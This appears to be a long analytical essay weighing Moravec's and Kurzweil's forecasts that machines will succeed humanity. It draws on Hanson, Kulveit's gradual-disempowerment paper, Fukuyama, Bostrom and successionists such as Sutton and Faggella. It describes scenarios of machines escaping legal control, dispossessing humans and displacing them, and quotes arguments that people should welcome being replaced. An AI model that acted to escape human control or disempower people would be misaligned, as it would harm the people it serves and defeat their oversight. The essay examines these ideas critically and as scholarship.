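### Can law hold back competition?

Moravec's scenario relies on law to restrain superintelligent companies for decades. Machines escape only because their parent companies fail, and voters could foresee this and require, for example, that a space division shut down if it lost its parent. Moravec replies that built-in laws would matter less as the machines altered themselves. Yet he expects Exes to keep basic principles, which he calls constitutions, almost unchanged through many redesigns. He also thinks former companies would probably retain much of corporate law. If a constitution can preserve honesty, it could presumably preserve a rule against harming the Earth.

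A better reply is that one failure might be enough. Suppose 999 colonies obey a rule that limits their growth to 5 per cent a year, and one colony breaks it and grows at 10 per cent. After about 150 years, that colony will be as large as all the others combined. The others could stop it easily at first, so the outcome depends on whether they notice and are willing to act.

Moravec is inconsistent about how much choice people have. He often describes the takeover as something that will simply happen. But at the end of *Mind Children* he says that humans, unlike evolution, can choose goals and guide "the watchmaker's hand", and that he has been arguing for one such goal. If people can choose to encourage machine successors, they may also be able to choose not to.

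### Who does the selecting?

Natural selection needs designs that vary, pass on their features and succeed at different rates. Robots could meet all these conditions and still evolve to suit us, because customers would decide which designs get copied. Dogs became friendlier over thousands of years of competing for human favour. Moravec agrees that makers will design household robots to please their owners, and he expects only companies with attractive services to survive.

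This protection is weaker than it looks. Customers select for whatever they will buy, and Moravec expects companies to understand human psychology well enough to steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers". Owners also compete with one another and can pass that pressure on to their machines. If a cautious owner keeps a person in charge of every decision, a rival who lets the machines decide faster may take the business.

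In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) considers what this pressure might do to minds that people copy for profit. He supposes that uploading arrives before human-level AI, and that copying is then so cheap that Darwinian evolution could again strongly influence human values. If a copy of a good lawyer costs $1 an hour to run and earns $50, making more copies is profitable until competition between them pushes the wage down to about $1. Uploads who value life even when it is short and hard would become the most common.

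Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes in detail a world of brain emulations, or "ems". They mostly work in virtual reality, and a typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a human. Many are short-lived copies made for a single task. The economy might double every month, and the era could end within a year or two.

The economist Bryan Caplan objects on the blog Econlib (2016) that employers would copy the most "robot-like" people, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". Hanson disputes this. If Caplan is right, this selection would make the ems easier to control, at least while humans still chose whom to copy.

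Hanson and Moravec disagree about whether uploaded humans or artificial minds will dominate, mainly because they disagree about which will come first. Hanson expects brain emulations, or "ems", to take over the economy because they will have no artificial rivals when they arrive, whereas Moravec expects uploads to enter a cyberspace already full of minds built for it. Moravec's order now looks more likely, because AI has advanced quickly while nobody has faithfully emulated even a worm.

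### Would the pensions last?

Neither Kurzweil nor Moravec expects most people to live on wages. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, argues that machines first raise wages by making people more productive at the remaining jobs, then lower them by taking over those jobs too. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument about AI that can replace people at every task, in which case people would need another source of income.

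Moravec says companies would get most of their income from human customers, but that money would first come from the companies' own taxes. Suppose companies pay 100 in tax, the state pays it out in pensions, and the pensioners spend it on the companies' products. The companies have their money back and the pensioners have the products. People have some power over individual companies because they can choose which ones survive, but companies as a group gain nothing from having human customers and take part only because somebody can make them pay the tax.

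Companies could also move. Moravec expects communities that tax companies too heavily to drive them away and learn "modesty of expectation". But if communities compete to attract companies, pensions could fall a long way before they stabilize.

Moravec uses the Gulf kingdoms to show that people can live well on wealth they don't produce. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use oil-funded states as a warning in *Gradual Disempowerment*. A government funded by oil rather than by taxes on its citizens has less reason to listen to them, and one funded by taxes on AI companies might behave the same way. The Gulf examples show that rulers sometimes share wealth even when they don't depend on their citizens' work. They are weaker evidence that citizens could insist on a share, as Moravec's plan requires.

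Hanson's humans live on investments instead. In a conversation Caplan describes on Econlib, Hanson says that the few remaining biological humans might keep a high standard of living while most of their descendants live near subsistence. Their wealth depends on property rights surviving a period that would feel like a thousand years or more to a typical em. Kulveit and colleagues mention a discouraging precedent in the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution with most of the advantages but lost power to entrepreneurs.

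### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought to function. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI replaces that labour, people lose the influence that comes from being needed, and their deliberate choices become easier to ignore. This can happen without any AI system rebelling, because each company and government only has to follow its own incentives.

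Moravec looks forward to a culture that no longer depends on human bodies. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a similar account of culture but emphasizes that this dependence has limited the damage a culture could do, since an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Machines could keep such an ideology going. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, accepts this point.

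Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the state to redistribute income when markets stop paying wages would make people more dependent on the state just as the state becomes less dependent on them. The follow-up essay *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* compares hopes that one system will make up for another's failure to a shell game, and Moravec's pension plan fits that description well.

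The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the first, people stay rich but have little influence over what the economy is for, much like Moravec's pensioners. In the second, they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. Moravec expects relative disempowerment on Earth and something like absolute disempowerment for humans in space who are slow to adapt.

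| | Moravec | Hanson | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What replaces human workers | Robots and automated companies | Copies of emulated people | AI systems of any kind |
| What supports humans afterwards | Taxes on companies | Investments | Possibly taxes or investments, but neither is secure |
| How humans lose influence | Machines in space escape the law | Ems outnumber and outpace them | Institutions no longer need them |

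The argument needs only the claim that societies had to keep enough people alive and productive, which seems true even of very badly run ones. Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) objects, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" This would be a serious problem if the argument relied on the stronger claim that people had planned their societies.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the more damaging criticism that such scenarios include the feedback that speeds up the process but leave out the resistance it would provoke. People act on what they expect, so fear of being replaced could cause political upheaval long before machines were able to replace anyone. Moravec does expect voters to revolt against the owners of robots, but in his account retired humans are remarkably calm after that. Still, resistance might fail. Kulveit and colleagues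 argue that AI would strengthen police and surveillance while making strikes less effective.

Moravec welcomes the eventual replacement of humans by robots, while Kulveit and colleagues regard the loss of human influence as a catastrophe that might end in extinction. They also disagree about how long people could stay in charge on Earth. Moravec trusts voters to control companies that no longer need people, provided engineers build the right laws into the machines. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as compulsory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule cuts profits, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind those that don't. Moravec's built-in laws would face the same problem unless every country where a company could settle agreed to require them.

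## Whether the successors would be human

If machines ended up doing all the thinking, Moravec would say that our children had taken over, while Kurzweil would say that humanity had grown. They could disagree about this even if they agreed on every fact about the machines, because they mean different things by "human".

A test case makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose that, long after humans have stopped working as engineers, our machines design a new mind, "the newcomer". It runs on hardware but has no body it can feel or move. It has no parents and isn't a copy of anyone, so it remembers nothing of human life.

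### Kurzweil's definition

Kurzweil would count the successors as human, or at least as part of a human world. In 2005 he wrote that after the Singularity there would be no distinction between human and machine. He thought a human quality would remain, because ours is "the species that inherently seeks to extend its physical and mental reach". In Fortune in November 2026, he similarly said that "the whole point of humans is to go to greater frontiers".

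Kurzweil's account of what makes us human could be a discovery about humans or a new definition of the word. Chemists made a discovery when they found that diamonds are carbon, and everyone went on calling the same stones diamonds. Astronomers changed a definition in 2006, when they stopped classing Pluto as a planet, though Pluto itself had not changed. If Kurzweil has made a discovery, his account should pick out the beings we already call human. Instead, it would include intelligent aliens who built telescopes and cured their own diseases, and exclude a shepherd who wanted nothing more than he had.

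Kurzweil could reply that he is describing the species as a whole, so the shepherd is human because he belongs to a restless species. But then we need another way to tell who belongs to the species, and the usual test is descent from human parents, which the newcomer fails.

Kurzweil comes close to admitting that he is changing the meaning of "human" when he writes in his 2001 essay that our civilisation will remain human, "although our understanding of the term will move beyond its strictly biological origins". Calling a civilisation human is easier to defend than calling each of its members human. Irish monks, for example, in a sense kept Roman civilisation going by continuing to write Latin after the western Roman empire fell, though they were not Romans themselves.

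Kurzweil's claim is easier to judge without the disputed word "human". He is then predicting that the future will contain beings who extend their limits and who owe their existence to us. Some people might welcome that, but those who fear losing their humanity are usually thinking of things like friendship, humour and bringing up children, and these beings could extend their limits without any of them. Kurzweil also predicts that our technology will match and then exceed the best human traits. That would answer the fear much better, but it is a separate forecast that his definition does not support.

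### A nature that everyone shares

The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama thinks that political equality depends on what we count as human. Fukuyama (2004), in *Transhumanism*, a contribution to a magazine feature on the world's most dangerous ideas, argues roughly as follows:

1. People differ greatly in looks, strength and intelligence.
2. They have equal rights because they share a human essence that matters far more than these differences.
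3. Transhumanists want to change that essence.
4. If they succeed, we will lose the basis for treating everyone as equals.

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Fukuyama calls the human essence "Factor X". He defines it as the combination of reason, language, moral choice, emotion and other traits in a human whole, not as any single ability. A successor might reason and talk, but it would lack the emotions that evolved along with the other traits, so it would not be human by Fukuyama's definition.

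He also warns that our good and bad traits are linked. If we weren't aggressive we couldn't defend ourselves, he says, and if we never felt jealousy we would never feel love. This is a decent reason to be cautious about editing human emotions, though he asserts the links without demonstrating them. If he is right, a mind designed from scratch could be very unlike ours, even if its designers copied only the traits they admired.

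If equal rights rest on a shared essence that outweighs the gap between a brilliant physicist and someone with a severe learning disability, it is hard to see why a better memory would destroy that essence. Fukuyama also recalls that women and black people did not count when Thomas Jefferson wrote that all men are created equal. They gained rights when others accepted that differences once thought essential were irrelevant, and someone could argue that being made of silicon is irrelevant too.

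*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) argues that Fukuyama treats moral recognition as a fixed quantity, so that including new beings would push someone else out. Western societies have extended full moral status to more and more groups without taking it away from those who already had it.

The new beings might also be much more powerful than us. The lawyer George Annas and two colleagues feared that posthumans would enslave or slaughter ordinary people, or that ordinary people would attack first. Bostrom replies that the tallest 90 per cent of the population could already gang up and kill the shortest tenth, but that laws and institutions prevent this. He expects a continuum of modified people rather than two opposed species.

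The reply is convincing for modest enhancements but much less so for Moravec's robots, which would not lie on any continuum with us and might not need our institutions. Bostrom treats that case separately. He says that anyone who wanted to create a being capable of taking over the planet would have to ensure that it had humane inclinations, and that the programmer of a superintelligent machine should have to make a strong case that launching it was safer than the alternative.

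### A beginning that nobody planned

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas is more concerned with how people come into existence. Nobody chooses their own genes, and until recently nobody else chose them either. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), he argues that this element of chance helps people to see their lives as their own to shape and to see one another as equals.

Suppose parents genetically design a daughter to be a musician. She can argue with them about the lessons they make her take, and she can give up the violin, but she can't contest the genes they chose in the same way. Her parents have also shaped her in a way she can never shape them. Habermas would allow genetic changes that prevent serious disease, because we can assume the child would agree to them, but he thinks enhancement would damage relations between free and equal people.

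Bostrom answers that the daughter has as much choice as she would if chance had picked her genes, and more if the changes make her healthier or widen her talents. He says people once predicted that children would suffer severe psychological harm if they learned they came from a test tube, and the prediction was entirely false. He adds that no one would ban playing Mozart to pregnant women if it turned out to make their children musical. The philosopher Hans Jonas worried that such technology would put future people in bondage to the dead. Bostrom replies that our descendants will have better technology and could reverse any choice they disliked.

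These replies work well when parents are choosing health or general ability, but less well when a designer chooses what someone will want. The machines that build the newcomer must give it goals as well as abilities, and the newcomer might be able to change those goals but never want to. Moravec's automated companies are in the same position, because legislators write the law into the modules that set the companies' aims. Habermas's complaint about unequal relations fully applies to them, though most people would worry more about powerful robots whose goals nobody had chosen.

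Still, an unplanned beginning can't be what makes someone human. A woman whose parents had selected all her genes would be human, and Habermas's concern for her makes sense only if she is. Moravec's "superintelligent wildlife" could evolve among the asteroids without anyone planning it, but it wouldn't be human. The unplanned beginning Habermas describes is a condition for living together as equals, which the newcomer and its makers would probably fail to meet.

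### How information lost its body

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles (1999) starts *How We Became Posthuman* from the brain surgery that Moravec imagined. She says that her book "began with a roboticist's dream that struck me as a nightmare". She wondered how someone as intelligent as Moravec could believe that a mind might leave its body and arrive unchanged in a completely different medium.

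Her answer is historical. In the 1940s the engineer Claude Shannon and the mathematician Norbert Wiener worked out a way to measure information by how improbable a message is:

information in bits = −log₂(probability of the message)

A message with a 90% probability carries about 0.15 bits, and one with a 10% probability carries about 3.3 bits. The formula leaves out what the message means and what carries it, so the same number of bits can travel as ink, electric current or nerve impulses. This was just what telephone engineers needed. Shannon saw no close connection between his work and questions of meaning.

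Other people were less careful with this definition. According to Hayles, it was a small step from there to imagining information as "a kind of bodiless fluid" that could flow between materials without loss. By the 1950s Wiener was suggesting that it was theoretically possible to telegraph a human being. Hayles calls Moravec's operation the successor to the Turing test. Turing's test was meant to show that machines could think, and the "Moravec test" was meant to show that they could hold a human consciousness. She compares the Turing test to a magic trick in which the audience accepts the important assumption before it starts watching for the deception.

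Hayles objects that "human being is first of all embodied being". The human body carries a long evolutionary history that machines don't share, and she thinks this history affects human thought and action at every level. A machine successor would have hardware, but its awareness would develop very differently from ours. She expects people and machines to form partnerships, with a limit to how seamlessly they can join.

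Hayles does not want to preserve the traditional idea of the human, and she thinks Moravec is too attached to it. In her view, his patient who chooses to become a program is still the independent individual of liberal political thought, who owns his body as property and now acquires immortality as well. Hayles would welcome a posthuman future in which people used information technology but accepted that they were finite and depended on the material world. She uses "posthuman" mainly for a way of thinking about ourselves, so someone with an unaltered body can be posthuman in her sense.

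Hayles's history helps to explain why uploading seems natural to so many people, but it doesn't refute the idea. A belief can have a dubious origin and still be true, and the argument from replacing neurons one at a time doesn't rely on Shannon's work. Her claim about bodies is stronger, and Moravec partly supports it, since he thinks that uploaded people would stop being human once their thinking kept no trace of a body. He and Hayles would therefore agree that such a mind isn't human, but they disagree about how much that matters.

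### Dignity without human ancestors

How we should treat our successors may be a more useful question than whether they are human. Bostrom distinguishes dignity as moral status, especially the right to a basic level of respect, from dignity as a kind of excellence or nobility, which some people have much more of than others. He argues that posthumans could have both. In his view, dignity depends on what we are and what we could become, not on our "pedigree". He wants rights for everyone who needs them, whether "flesh or silicon".

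Bostrom's position is as awkward for Kurzweil as it is for Fukuyama. If origins don't matter, coming from our civilisation doesn't strengthen a successor's claim to rights, and having no human parents doesn't weaken it. The successor could deserve rights without being human, so Kurzweil would not need to broaden the meaning of "human" to include it. Bostrom doesn't specify which properties would entitle it to those rights. Consciousness is the obvious candidate, but there is no direct test for it.

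The bioethicist Leon Kass fears that becoming posthuman would itself be degrading. He predicts that anyone who masters their own nature will end up like a "contented cow", and cites Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Bostrom replies that the novel's characters are less than human rather than more, because their rulers have deliberately stunted their minds. He accepts that some people might freely choose to become something worse, but thinks education and persuasion are better remedies than a ban.

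Dignity as excellence may be harder to carry over to posthumans than Bostrom suggests. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* complains that he uses the philosopher Aurel Kolnai's work on dignity but ignores Kolnai's warnings against the kind of posthuman world Bostrom imagines. We admire people who stay calm in danger partly because it is difficult. Someone who could switch off fear, as Moravec's patient edits out boredom, would be just as calm, but it is less clear that we would admire them for it.

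### Agar's middle position

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement, which he defines as raising important abilities far beyond what is currently possible for humans. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that the value of an experience can depend on what kind of being has it. He says a radically enhanced person might be delighted with their new life but could lose experiences that humans are right to value, and that we have good reason to care about that loss now.

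If a mother, like Moravec's patient, thought a thousand times faster than before, a ten-second wait for her child to answer a question would feel to her like nearly three hours. She could slow herself down, but then she would give up the enhancement whenever she talked to her family.

It is hard to say where moderate enhancement ends. A hundred successive improvements of 5 per cent would multiply an ability by about 130, yet each would look modest to someone who already had the previous ones. Agar can reply that a boundary can be vague and still exist, like the one between a hill and a mountain. This is fair in theory, but it won't help much if each improvement gives people an advantage over their neighbours.

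A critic could also say that adults have lost many of the pleasures of early childhood, and few of them want to go back. Agar needs to show only that beings like us have reason to refuse a posthuman life, not that it would be worse by some neutral standard. Such a reason seems plausible for someone who mostly values a life among other humans. But the argument doesn't apply to the newcomer, which has never been human and so has lost nothing. This makes it a better argument against Kurzweil's merger than against building Moravec's robots.

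### The religious reading

The hope that people will receive new bodies and live for ever in a better world is much older than computers. The religion scholar Robert Geraci argues that Kurzweil and Moravec have inherited it. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identifies three main elements in early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world, and Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, finds counterparts in both men's books:

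- **Alienation.** The ancient writers saw good people suffering in a world full of evil. Kurzweil and Moravec complain of slow brains and short lives, and Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of death.
- **A new world.** God will establish a kingdom without evil. In the modern version, intelligent machines create a paradise in cyberspace and turn the universe into something that thinks.
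- **New bodies.** The saved receive glorified bodies so that they can live in the kingdom, and uploaded people leave their biological bodies behind.

In both versions the outcome is certain, because God guarantees it in the Christian one and evolution guarantees it in the machine one. The dead can also return in both. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add that both have two stages. In the Christian version, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the New Jerusalem, while in the other, robots bring an earthly paradise before machines replace biological life.

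The parallel is inexact, since neither man's forecast involves a God who judges people, and the losers in Moravec's cyberspace are inefficient rather than wicked. But Kurzweil hardly hides the resemblance. Geraci notes that Kurzweil has called his work a "spiritual quest". Kurzweil recalls spending six months at a time studying different religions during his Unitarian education, and says that the religion he was really raised with was "veneration for human creativity and the power of ideas".

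The comparison probably helps explain why these forecasts became popular in the United States and why they took this form. Geraci contrasts them with attitudes in Japan, where people in the Shinto tradition see spiritual power in manufactured objects as well as natural ones. When Japanese factories first introduced industrial robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals for them. People could welcome robots this way without expecting to escape their own bodies, which suggests that the technology doesn't lead everyone to the same hopes. Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) still draws on Geraci's work to describe Moravec, Kurzweil and their "more contemporary emissaries".

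The comparison with religion doesn't show whether the forecasts are true. In 2010 Geraci wrote that the promises were important "whether or not they are plausible", which seems right. Geraci later argues in *Engineering Prophecies* that the religious connections cast doubt on the arrival of transcendent machines, since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. But the ancient prophets relied on revelation, while Kurzweil and Moravec rely on measurements that other people can check, and Geraci concedes that technological progress is quantifiable. The prophets' failures are therefore little evidence against the newer forecasts. Cataract surgery works, even though restoring sight to the blind is a very old religious promise.

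The resemblance is a reason to look for wishful thinking, particularly where either man treats the outcome as inevitable, but we have to examine the arguments to find it. Geraci does some of this in the same essay. He objects that exponential growth requires resources that are limited and that better email software is a very long way from a godlike machine, and neither objection depends on the resemblance to the Book of Revelation.

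## Whether being replaced could be good

Moravec expects machines to replace us and thinks we should be pleased about it. Some people in AI now agree with him, and their critics call the view successionism. Its supporters often argue both that succession will happen and that it would be good, but the first claim doesn't support the second, just as the fact that everyone ages doesn't make aging good.

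### The case for welcoming succession

In the prologue to *Mind Children*, Moravec writes that our machines will one day seek their own fortunes while we, "their aged parents, silently fade away". He thinks little need be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025), which argues against such views, quotes him calling the machines "ourselves in more potent form". In *Robot*, Moravec concludes that we should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

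Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly holds a similar view. The physicist Max Tegmark heard him argue with Elon Musk at a party. In Tegmark's account in *Life 3.0* (2017), Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and accused Musk of being "speciesist" for treating silicon-based life as inferior. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk has a similar story, in which Musk answers that he is pro-human. These are other people's accounts of private arguments, so they are weak evidence of exactly what Page believes.

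Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to found the field of reinforcement learning, has defended succession in public. In September 2025 he gave Patel a four-part argument that it is inevitable:

1. Nobody governs humanity as a whole, and people don't agree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
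4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton accepts that the outcome could still be good or bad, but he encourages people to think positively. He takes "the point of view of the universe", from which he sees four great stages: dust, stars, planets with life on them, and now designed beings. Living things can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, produce intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works. Sutton thinks we will understand the minds we design, and will therefore be able to change them in new ways. In *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) says that we should embrace this step "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

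His contrast between copying and designing doesn't fit present-day AI very well. Engineers train neural networks without understanding in detail how they work, so the networks are somewhat like children in this respect.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, is more selective about what should replace us. He hosts a podcast, The Trajectory, that asks what should come after humanity. In the notes to one episode, Faggella, in *The Lynchpin Factors to Achieving AGI Governance*, states the aim of defining and creating a "worthy successor". By this he means an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He sets two main conditions:

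- It must be conscious.
- It must keep developing new abilities and new kinds of experience. Faggella borrows the biological term "autopoiesis" for this.

*The people who want AI to replace humanity*, an article from the news site Vox, describes an invitation-only symposium that Faggella organised at the New York Academy of Sciences. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told Carson he was brave to come, since he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him.

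These writers emphasise different things, but their views suggest a common argument:

1. What matters is minds and what they experience and achieve, not which species they belong to.
2. Machine minds could experience and achieve far more than we can.
3. They would inherit our culture, which makes them our children in an important sense.
4. Parents are glad when their children surpass them.
5. So we should be glad to let machines succeed us.

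### Would anyone be there?

If the machines felt nothing, their achievements would benefit nobody. Bostrom describes such a future in *Superintelligence* (2014), where competing minds hand over more and more of their work to specialised programs until nothing conscious remains, leaving a society of technological wonders "with nobody there to benefit". Moravec's uploaded humans do much the same when they buy programs from AIs to replace their own ways of thinking. Moravec treats this as successful adaptation and doesn't ask whether their experience would survive it.

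Leithauser noticed in 1989 that Moravec passed over this problem quickly. In *Mind Children*, Moravec first puts "pleasure" and "pain" in quotation marks, as names for the messages that signal a robot's success or trouble. He then drops the quotation marks and writes as if the words meant the same for robots as for people.

For someone who simply adds up value, doubts about whether the machines would be conscious don't defeat the argument. By Moravec's figures, the Earth's atoms could hold about 10^30 minds, or roughly 10^20 times the present human population. Even a one-in-a-billion chance that these minds were conscious would seem to justify turning the Earth, and everyone on it, into computers. Most people would take this as a good reason to think value doesn't add up so simply.

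Without that calculation, the first two premises support only the conclusion that it would be good for machine minds to exist alongside us. Moravec's figures imply that machines would lose very little by leaving the Earth to humans, so he needs a separate reason why they should replace us.

The calculation isn't a reason to hurry either. If a civilisation of machines would last a billion years, a century spent finding out whether such machines would be conscious would be a delay of only a ten-millionth of that time, which is well worth it to avoid a billion years in which nobody is conscious. A century of research might not settle the matter, and less careful people might build the machines first. But anyone who wants a worthy successor should at least want to slow those people down, and Faggella has called the present race to build AGI reckless.

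### What the machines would inherit

Human children resemble their parents partly through genes and partly through upbringing. A baby already has the capacity for attachment, fear and sympathy, while a machine has only what its makers and its training give it.

To make robots kind, Moravec proposes in *After Life* that later robots should model the mental states of those around them. If a module generated a trouble message whenever the model showed distress, the robot would learn "to act in a kindly manner". But it might also learn to prevent distress by keeping everyone sedated. Human children rarely pose this risk, because they already have other feelings about people.

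Today's language models inherit our culture more directly than Moravec's robots would have, since they learn from vast amounts of human writing. But a system can learn what people value without sharing those values, just as a successful con artist understands honesty without practising it.

Patel accepted all four parts of Sutton's argument but did not think kinship was enough to make succession good. If we expected the next generation of humans to be Nazis, he said, we would worry about handing them power even though they were our descendants. Sutton replied that most people have little influence over the world as it is. He considers the current situation "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change. Patel answered that someone living under the last tsar could have wanted change and still asked what kind before supporting the Bolsheviks.

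This seems right, and Sutton didn't really resist it. Patel suggested treating AI as good parents treat children, by teaching it to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, but not planning its whole life. Sutton doubted that there are values everyone agrees on. Patel doubted it too, but pointed out that people raise children without such agreement.

Even if the machines kept our culture, it might mean nothing to them. Leithauser argues that we can appreciate *Hamlet* or *Gilgamesh* because we share the characters' helplessness against death. Machines that don't die could store every line without being moved by any of it. Moravec also hopes to preserve what other species have learned, and suggests that the simplest organisms might contribute little more than the information in their DNA. A record of a forest's DNA would be useful, but someone who loved the forest would not feel that it had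 survived.

### Children do not usually evict their parents

Parents are often delighted when their children surpass them, but this doesn't normally require the parents to disappear, since the generations live side by side for decades. Most people would be horrified by a son who took his parents' house and left them to starve. The comparison therefore supports the long retirement Moravec imagines for humans much better than his suggestion that we should fade away.

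Parents choose to have children, but a few companies are building these machines and making that choice for everyone, including people who want to leave the world to their sons and daughters. Kulveit argues that most humans want their children to inherit the future, and that the main ways to bring about succession by machines are therefore force and trickery.

Sutton told Patel that he wants change to be voluntary, but his argument makes this difficult. He says succession is inevitable partly because nobody can decide for humanity as a whole, and if so, nobody can consent for humanity either. Individuals could agree to changes in their own lives, but they couldn't agree on their neighbours' behalf to give machines control of the planet.

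Kulveit also quotes Sutton as saying we "don't treat our children as machines that must be controlled". But parents do control small children, and give them more freedom as they show they can use it well. The comparison would justify keeping control of AI until people had good reason to trust it.

Sutton says it is our choice whether to celebrate the machines as offspring or be horrified by them. We can choose what to call them, but that won't affect how they treat us.

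### Loyalty to one's own kind

Someone could accept that a machine's experiences matter as much as ours and still prefer that humans continue. In *Why I am not a successionist*, Panickssery (2025) says she prefers her family to other people with similar qualities. She would not let anyone sterilise or kill her relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people. She feels the same way about humanity, and doesn't claim that biological humans have more objective value than anything else could.

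The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of this attitude in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death. He argues that the universe has no point of view, so nothing is important or unimportant to it. Humans don't need to prove that they have cosmic importance before they can care about one another. This is a good reply to Sutton, who asks us to adopt the universe's point of view and claims that it favours machines.

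Williams also denies that loyalty to humans is like racism. Racists usually feel they need a further justification, such as a false claim about other people's intelligence. Someone who rescues a stranger because the stranger is human has already given an ordinary and intelligible reason.

In Williams's most famous example, benevolent, fair-minded and much wiser aliens take over the management of the Earth and conclude, after careful thought, that the world would be better without humans. He thinks the only question left to ask a person who agrees with them is "Which side are you on?" We could resist the aliens without finding a mistake in their reasoning.

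The Australian philosopher Peter Singer, who popularised the idea that speciesism resembles racism, was not persuaded. In a 2009 reply he observed that people ask this question during wars and ethnic conflicts, usually to suggest that doubters are traitors. A member of a ruling race could ask it too. Williams therefore needs to explain why loyalty to a species is acceptable when loyalty to a race often isn't, and saying that people find loyalty to their species natural isn't enough.

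A commenter on Panickssery's essay made a similar point. Panickssery had said biology hardwired her preference for her own kind, and he replied that he had a hardwired preference for hurting people who opposed him, which he worked hard to suppress. He also thought humans might come to love a new kind of being as much as they love their grandchildren, but he would want to meet it before accepting it as a successor.

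Loyalty can justify some acts but not others. A father may save his own child from a fire before someone else's, but he may not kill another child to get a transplant for his own. In the same way, loyalty to humanity could justify refusing to give up our place to machines without justifying cruelty to machines that can suffer. It also gives us a particularly good reason not to build a successor, because a being that will never exist can't complain that we wronged it. Someone who judges the future only by how much value it contains would still consider the successor's absence a loss.

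This kind of loyalty gives humans a reason to prefer humans, but a machine could have the same sort of reason to prefer its own kind. It doesn't show that an impartial observer ought to favor humans.

### Three outcomes

People use "replacement" for at least three different outcomes:

- **Humans die out by choice.** People might stop having children, for instance, or all upload themselves.
- **Humans live on beside the machines.** They might be rich and safe, but they would no longer lead.
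- **Machines kill or dispossess humans.** They might attack us, or simply take the land and energy we need.

Arguments for one of these outcomes can seem to support another. Pride in one's children is a reason to accept the second outcome but not the third. Kulveit complains that successionists defend the mild claim that some kind of succession may one day be desirable, then act as if they had defended whatever kind we are likely to get.

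| | Dying out by choice | Living on beside machines | Death or dispossession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Accepts it once we can no longer contribute | Expects it on Earth for a time | Expects it for slow adapters in space, without much regret |
| Sutton | Accepts it | Accepts it | Has said both that we shouldn't resist and that change should be voluntary |
| Faggella | Accepts it for a worthy successor | Thinks humans can't stay in charge for ever | His two conditions don't rule it out |
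| Kurzweil | Expects merger instead | Expects machines to look after people who decline to merge | Rejects it |
| Panickssery | Accepts gradual change that each generation endorses | Doesn't discuss it | Rejects it |
| Kulveit | Perhaps, once humanity is much wiser | Only if people keep real influence | Rejects it |

Page's reported remarks don't distinguish between the three. Sutton's position has varied. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that the machines may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist. That is very different from the voluntary change he described to Patel.

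Faggella's two conditions cover what the successor must be like, but not how it must treat the people it succeeds. A conscious and endlessly inventive mind that killed everyone would meet both. Faggella would probably win more support if he added a third condition about the transition.

The species could also end without anybody dying. In a 2017 blog post, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that humans could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that merging, the outcome he prefers, would also make our species extinct, since everyone would become a digital being. This may be true, but it would be unlike the extinction of the dodo if every human chose to become something else and survived. The more serious worry is that many people would not have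 chosen it. Altman has at least changed his tone since then. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* quotes him writing in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them".

A successor might also appeal to someone who doesn't want humanity to end. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, argue that humans have absolute intrinsic value and that we should prevent our extinction. But if climate change or an incurable virus were about to kill us, they think a successor that could preserve this value and hand it down might be useful. This seems sensible as insurance against a virus, but it would be much less reliable if a hostile AI caused our extinction, because that AI would probably try to take the successor's computers for itself.

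### Bill Joy's call to stop

If replacement would be bad, one option is not to build what might replace us. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, argued for this in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* published in April 2000. He had started to worry after meeting Kurzweil at a conference, and had also read Moravec. He thought that robots "would in no sense be our children" and that we might well lose our humanity by trying to become like them.

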